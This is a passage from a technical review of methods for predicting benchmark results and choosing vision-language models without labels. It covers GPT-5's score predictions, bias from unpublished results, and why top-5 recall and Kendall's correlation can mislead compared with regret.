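GPT-5 was clearly better than the alternatives, but an average error of almost 15 points is too large for most decisions. If the hospital requires an accuracy of 75%, a prediction of 80% is only weak evidence that a model meets the requirement. The predictions are better at identifying large differences in difficulty. For puzzles from a radio programme, the system predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of those meant for live callers and 14% of those meant to take listeners a week. The real figures were 65% and 6%.

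Letting GPT-5 search for related papers reduced its error on the older results only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0, and searching made Qwen3-32B's predictions worse. Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but it could reveal about 70% of the papers containing the answers, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

GPT-5 may still recognise a dataset after its name is removed, because a description that mentions radio puzzles, for example, fits few benchmarks. The 2025 results are a better test for memorisation, because their papers appeared after GPT-5's training data ended. Some of them concern older datasets, but the error was almost the same on new datasets (15.1) as on established ones (14.7). In the strictest test, GPT-5 predicted 79 results reported in new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. The error was 15.0 without search and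 14.1 with it. Memorised scores therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's accuracy.

GPT-5's stated confidence helped indicate how accurate its predictions were. In the test on new papers, the 23 predictions with a confidence above 50% had an average error of 9.3 points. Errors also tended to fall as confidence rose in the larger collection, but more steeply for the older results. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have seen similar examples in training, in which case its confidence would partly reflect how familiar the examples were.

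These tests compare datasets for two fixed models, which is the dataset-centric problem. They don't show that GPT-5 could rank forty pathology models on one set of photographs. Like captions, descriptions may be more useful for predicting a dataset's difficulty than for choosing the best model.

### Scores that nobody published

All the methods that learn from public scores will overestimate a model if its developer publishes only its better results, and testing the methods by hiding some of the published scores won't reveal this. Suppose a model is exactly average over 40 benchmarks, but its developer publishes only the 20 results that are above average. The predictions for the other 20 will be too high. A test that hides some of the published scores will still show small errors, because those scores really are high.

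*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to correct for this kind of selection with a standard statistical model that estimates the correlation between the unexplained part of a result and the unexplained part of the decision to report it. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates included 0.87 for two ImageNet test sets and −0.90 for machine translation, so even the direction of the bias is unclear. A reliable correction would need a variable that affects whether a result is reported but not how good it is, such as a conference's page limit.

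Some pairs of models and datasets have no recorded score because nobody would expect the model to work on the dataset. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the predicted score by the estimated probability that the model and dataset are compatible. Their network learns compatibility by treating randomly chosen unrecorded pairs as incompatible, so it may also learn which models people usually test and score a suitable but obscure model too low.

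Published scores can also be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines an undisclosed Chatbot Arena policy that let developers privately test several variants of a model and selectively withdraw scores. If ten equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Even without private testing, the top model has probably benefited from luck. Ranks are also uncertain, so a method that learns from them is partly learning noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this uncertainty for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The 80% interval ran from 1st to 6th place for each of the two leading models, and from 5th to 21st for two models tied for 9th.

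### Datasets unlike those in the table

Predicting a new column also assumes that the dataset resembles some of those already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had another benchmark whose scores correlated with theirs at 0.85 or more, positively or negatively. This figure may overstate the chance that a new benchmark resembles an existing one, because some of the correlations rest on only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate that strongly about 7% of the time, so a benchmark with dozens of possible partners would usually have at least one such correlation by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about a correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web search, which they attribute to a sample of five leading models. They did not test audio, robotics or scientific simulators.

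Most of the tasks in the 609 datasets withheld from ModelLens were also in its training data. For example, 116 of the withheld datasets involve matching sentences with their translations, and many of these may differ from the training datasets mainly in the languages. ModelLens had a correlation of 0.78 on these 116 datasets and 0.83 on speech recognition, but only 0.58 on document retrieval and 0.50 on reordering search results. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower values to specialised skills that a model's size and family don't predict.

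The dataset features that matter may also depend on the field. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets. The ranking depended on measurable properties, such as how many items each user had rated and whether the order of the ratings mattered. The paper used such properties to rank algorithms for new datasets without running the algorithms. A general description of a dataset might not mention these properties.

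Withholding individual datasets doesn't test how well the predictions work on a new kind of task. Cai and colleagues ran the equivalent test for models by removing 13 whole families, including Llama and Qwen, from the training data. The weighted correlation for ranking those models was −0.08, compared with 0.16 when the network had seen the families. They emphasise that the best model was in the predicted top ten about 78% of the time, but the rankings contained only about 18 models on average, so this is a lenient test. For the hospital, the corresponding test would remove every medical dataset from the training data, then rank models on one of them.

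## Testing the methods by the model they choose

Someone who will run only one model gains little from knowing which models should rank second to fifth, but the benchmark for choosing VLMs from text scores the whole predicted top five. It uses two ranking measures, top-5 recall and a version of Kendall's correlation, which Zohar and colleagues introduced and Yi and colleagues kept. In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues retested the same methods by the accuracy of the model each one ranks first.

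### What the ranking measures miss

Top-5 recall does not depend on the order of the predicted top five. Swapping the first and fifth models leaves recall unchanged, even though a user who runs the top-ranked model would now run a different one.

Recall also gives full credit for listing the fifth-best model and none for listing the sixth-best, even if their accuracies are almost equal. This matters because the benchmark's models include near-duplicates, such as copies of the same VLM saved after 31 and 32 passes through its training data. Listing the wrong copy can lower recall by 0.2 while barely reducing accuracy.

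The benchmark's version of Kendall's correlation covers only models that appear in both top fives, so it can leave out the model ranked first, which is the one the user would run. It also commonly defaults to zero because the top fives share fewer than three models. This happened on 13 of 22 datasets for TC-ESR, the method that weights past results by the similarity of datasets.

This default can even be higher than a calculated correlation. On photographs of pets, TC-ESR found three of the five best models but put them in reverse order, so its correlation was −1, the lowest possible. Its first choice was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the best model. On the street-distance task KITTI, it found none of the best five, so its correlation defaulted to zero, and its first choice was 12.5 points below the best.

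One method can rank a set of models better than another method does and still pick a worse model. In an invented example, models A to E have accuracies of 90%, 89%, 88%, 87% and 86%, and models F to I have 70%, 69%, 68% and 67%.

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted order | F, A, B, C, D, E, G, H, I | A, F, G, H, I, B, C, D, E |
| Top-5 recall | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kendall's correlation, shared models only | 1 | 0 |
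| Kendall's correlation, all nine models | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Model chosen | F | A |
| Regret in points | 20 | 0 |

Ranking 1 misplaces only one model, but that mistake changes which model is chosen. It still scores better, even on the ordinary Kendall's correlation over all nine models. Similarly, on the benchmark's traffic signs, SWAB had a recall of 0.6 and a perfect correlation but chose a model 8.7 points below the best, while TC-ESR had a recall of 0.2 and a correlation of zero but chose the best model.

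Rankings of very different quality can also lead to similarly good choices. *LEAD* (2025) compared five transferability measures on Caltech, a collection of object photographs. Their weighted Kendall's correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.78, but each chose a model with at least 99% of the best model's accuracy.

You et al. reasonably argued for rank correlation on the grounds that a model with a higher score should be better than one with a lower score. But a rank correlation combines many comparisons between models that the user will never run.

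### Regret on a common scale

Regret measures the loss directly, but it doesn't show how the chosen model compares with the others. A model five points below the best may still be one of the better ones if the models' accuracies range from 30% to 90%, but it is one of the worst if they range from 84% to 90%.

Dividing regret by the full range of accuracies would put datasets on a common scale, but one very weak model could make the range huge and every choice look good. Kwon and colleagues therefore use outlier-robust normalised regret, which takes the bottom of the range from the rule behind box plots:

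1. Find the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the models' accuracies.
2. Calculate the cut-off Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁), and take the lowest accuracy that is not below it. Call this accuracy ℓ.
3. Divide the regret by the distance from ℓ to the best accuracy:

normalised regret = (best accuracy − accuracy of chosen model) / (best accuracy − ℓ)

Suppose nine models have accuracies of 80%, 78%, 76%, 75%, 74%, 72%, 70%, 68% and 20%. The quartiles are 70% and 76%, so the cut-off is 70 − 1.5 × 6 = 61%. Only the model with 20% falls below it, so ℓ is 68%. Choosing the model with 74% has a regret of 6 points and a normalised regret of 6/12 = 50%. Dividing by the full range would give 6/60 = 10%, although the chosen model is only fifth out of nine. The outlier stays in the zoo, and a method that chose it would get a normalised regret of 60/12 = 500%.

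On the benchmark's flower photographs, the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy has a regret of 0.49 points, which is 2% of the range. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes, its regret is also 0.49 points, but that is 9% of the range. On the distance task with synthetic scenes, its regret is 9 points, or 99% of the range, so it is almost the worst choice apart from outliers.

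The robust version of normalised regret is less sensitive to a single very weak model, as intended. Setting the weakest model's accuracy on each dataset to zero changed it by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 6.5 points when regret was divided by the full range. But it still depends on which models are in the zoo. Removing the weakest fifth changed it by 6 points, so normalised regrets from different zoos aren't directly comparable.

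### Two leaks in the benchmark

A method that ranks models without labels must not use their accuracies on the target dataset, but Kwon and colleagues found that ModelGPT and SWAB used them in two ways.

The first leak was in how both methods chose the input scores for their linear models. They used the combination that ranked models best on average over all the datasets, including the target, so the true ranking on the target influenced the inputs used to predict it. The corrected version chooses the combination using only the other datasets.

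The second leak came from ImageNet. Both methods use ImageNet accuracy as an input, and ImageNet was also one of the targets, so for that dataset the input already contained the correct answer. The simple method of ranking models by their ImageNet accuracy therefore gave a perfect ranking on ImageNet. Dropping ImageNet as a target lowered this method's recall from 0.443 to 0.418. The corrected benchmark keeps ImageNet as a source and tests on the other 22 datasets.

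| Leak removed | ModelGPT recall | ModelGPT correlation | SWAB recall | SWAB correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.267 | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Choice of inputs | 0.435 | 0.252 | 0.496 | 0.302 |
| ImageNet as a target | 0.418 | 0.233 | 0.482 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.411 | 0.180 | 0.474 | 0.283 |

Removing both leaks lowered the four scores by an average of 14.3%. Much of this drop came from ModelGPT's correlation, which fell by a third. The two methods' recalls fell by only 6% and 7%, and SWAB still had the higher recall after the correction.

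### The corrected comparison

The table gives Kwon and colleagues' results for 43 VLMs on the 22 datasets. The medians are calculated from their results for individual datasets. "Average source regret" weights all source datasets equally. The best fixed model is the single model with the lowest average regret on the targets.

| Method | Mean regret in points | Median regret in points | Mean normalised regret | Top-5 recall | Different models chosen |
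|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 | 4.5 | 24.7% | 0.418 | 1 |
| Average rank | 7.35 | 4.0 | 25.7% | 0.418 | 1 |
| ModelGPT | 7.11 | 4.7 | 24.3% | 0.411 | 3 |
| SWAB | 7.39 | 4.7 | 25.8% | 0.474 | 5 |
| Average source regret | 5.83 | 2.3 | 22.6% | 0.318 | 2 |
| TC-ESR | 4.66 | 2.5 | 17.8% | 0.400 | 8 |
| Best fixed model | 5.52 | | 21.6% | | 1 |

SWAB has the highest recall and also the highest mean regret, although the four earlier methods are within 0.3 points of one another. TC-ESR has the lowest mean regret, but its median is slightly worse than that of average source regret, because its advantage comes mainly from a few datasets.

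The best fixed model gives the best result possible without adapting the choice to the dataset. A user could pick it in advance, but could not be sure it was the best without knowing the target accuracies. ModelGPT and SWAB were built to adapt their choice, but both did worse than the best fixed model. Both rarely changed their choice, with ModelGPT choosing the same model in 95% of cases and SWAB in 81%. The model they usually chose was not the best fixed model.

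Average source regret picked the best fixed model for 21 of the 22 targets using only the source datasets, so a user could have made those choices without hindsight.

Most of the gap between the earlier methods and the best fixed model comes from the retina scans, where most of those methods chose a model about 50 points below the best. Without that dataset, ModelGPT's mean regret is 5.08 points and the best fixed model's is 4.81, so the earlier methods still don't beat the best fixed model but no longer look much worse.

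The large losses on retina scans may partly reflect how the benchmark measures accuracy. Most scans in that collection show no disease, so a model that always answered "no disease" would have high accuracy but be useless to a clinic. Low regret means only that the chosen model does well on the measure used.

### How often recall and regret disagree

Kwon and colleagues also compared the methods in pairs on each dataset. Leaving out ties, the method with the higher recall chose the worse model in 25.7% of comparisons, and in those cases its model was 3.3 points worse on average. The method with the higher score on the benchmark's version of Kendall's correlation chose the worse model in 43.1% of comparisons, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

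Recall therefore indicated the better choice about three-quarters of the time. But ordering the six methods by mean recall and by mean regret gives a Kendall's correlation of −0.83, so methods with higher mean recall tended to choose worse models.

These results can both be true because methods often tie on recall where the choice of model affects accuracy most. On the retina scans, ImageNet accuracy, average rank and average source regret all had a recall of zero, but their regrets were 49.8, 42.9 and 20.6 points. These comparisons don't count towards the 25.7%, but they have a large effect on the mean regrets.

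The correlation of −0.83 is weak evidence of a general pattern. Six methods form only 15 pairs, and Kwon and colleagues designed two of the six themselves, to minimise regret. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes. TC-ESR found 44 of the 110 models in the true top fives, and ImageNet accuracy found 46. If TC-ESR had found 47, the correlation would have been about −0.41.

*How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that the choice of evaluation measure matters. The researchers compared five transferability measures, which need target labels, in hundreds of thousands of experiments with different combinations of models, datasets and evaluation measures. For choosing an image classifier to fine-tune, a variant of LEEP called N-LEEP came first in 80% to 93% of experiments when they judged by correlation. When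 they judged by the accuracy of the chosen model relative to the best, N-LEEP came first in only 30% and LogME in 53%. The experiments overlap heavily because they reuse 19 models and nine datasets, but the researchers weren't promoting a new selection method of their own.

### How reliable the new order is

TC-ESR's lead is based on 22 datasets, and Kwon and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They averaged the results of ModelGPT and SWAB over ten runs, which reduces the effect of the random noise added to captions but doesn't show how much the results depend on which datasets were used.

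We can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the results for individual datasets if we treat the 22 datasets as a random sample. TC-ESR leads ModelGPT by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, and average source regret by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. For normalised regret, it leads ModelGPT by 6.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.7. The methods could plausibly rank in a different order on another set of datasets.

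Agostinelli and colleagues found that changing the target dataset altered the ranking of the transferability measures more than changing the models or the evaluation measure did. For image classification, the average Kendall's correlation between the rankings on two targets was 0.62, so about one pair of measures in five switched places. For image segmentation, it was only 0.23.

The model zoo is also limited. It consists mainly of older CLIP-style models, along with BLIP and BEiT-3. Yang and colleagues included models trained on the newer DataComp, MetaCLIP and DFN data, but this zoo has none of those, and no pathology models. If one newer model were best on almost every dataset, choosing a model for each dataset would help less. Adding specialist models could make it help more, because a pathology model might be the best choice for tissue but do poorly on cars.

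The choice of models in the zoo can matter a great deal in a related benchmark, a common test of transferability measures. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined this test and found that the largest models win on most datasets. A fixed ranking based mainly on model size had an average weighted correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six measures tested. The fixed ranking may have benefited from hindsight, but it shows that a method can score well on such a benchmark without using the target dataset.

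Kwon and colleagues were also testing their own method, using regret, a measure they had introduced and had used to tune the method. To check whether this favored their method unfairly, they retuned the earlier methods for regret. ModelGPT's mean regret barely changed, and SWAB's rose from 7.39 to between 8.1 and 8.6 points. So the original tuning doesn't explain why the earlier methods lost, though SWAB's result shows that tuning for regret on source datasets can increase regret on the target.

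### When a ranking is still useful

A ranking is more useful if the laboratory can label some photographs and use them to test a short list of models. In the nine-model example, both rankings place A in their top five, so an accurate test of either top five would select A. The laboratory would then avoid the 20-point loss from choosing F, which one of the rankings puts first.

The list's value then depends on its best model. *ETran* (2023) measures how often the best model in the zoo is among the first k. *LEAD* divides the best accuracy on the list by the best accuracy in the zoo, so a list without the best model still scores well if it includes one that is almost as accurate. Top-5 recall is less suitable even for this purpose. A list with the best model and four poor ones has a recall of 0.2, while a list with the second- to fifth-best models has 0.8, but accurate testing would find a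 better model in the first list. Recall is more relevant if the laboratory needs alternatives because some models may be too slow or have an unsuitable licence.

SWAB drew up poor short lists for medical images, although its average recall of 0.474 makes it look like the best method for the job. Its lists included almost none of the five best models for retina scans and none for tissue slides, so labelling images to choose from the tissue list could not have found one of the five. TC-ESR's lists included one of the five on each.

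With labels, researchers can count how often a method finds the very best model, as *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) does alongside regret. This count alone can be misleading. In Kwon and colleagues' results, choosing by average rank found the best VLM on five datasets, while choosing by average source regret found it on only one. Average source regret still had the lower mean regret because its misses were usually smaller.

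Regret also allows a comparison between choosing a model without labels and labelling more data. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which ranks VLMs by the cues they rely on, made this comparison on three image collections. On two of them, the method's ranking gave a lower average regret than choosing by accuracy on any number of labelled test questions below 650. On the third, COCO, 100 labelled questions were enough to choose a better model than the method did.
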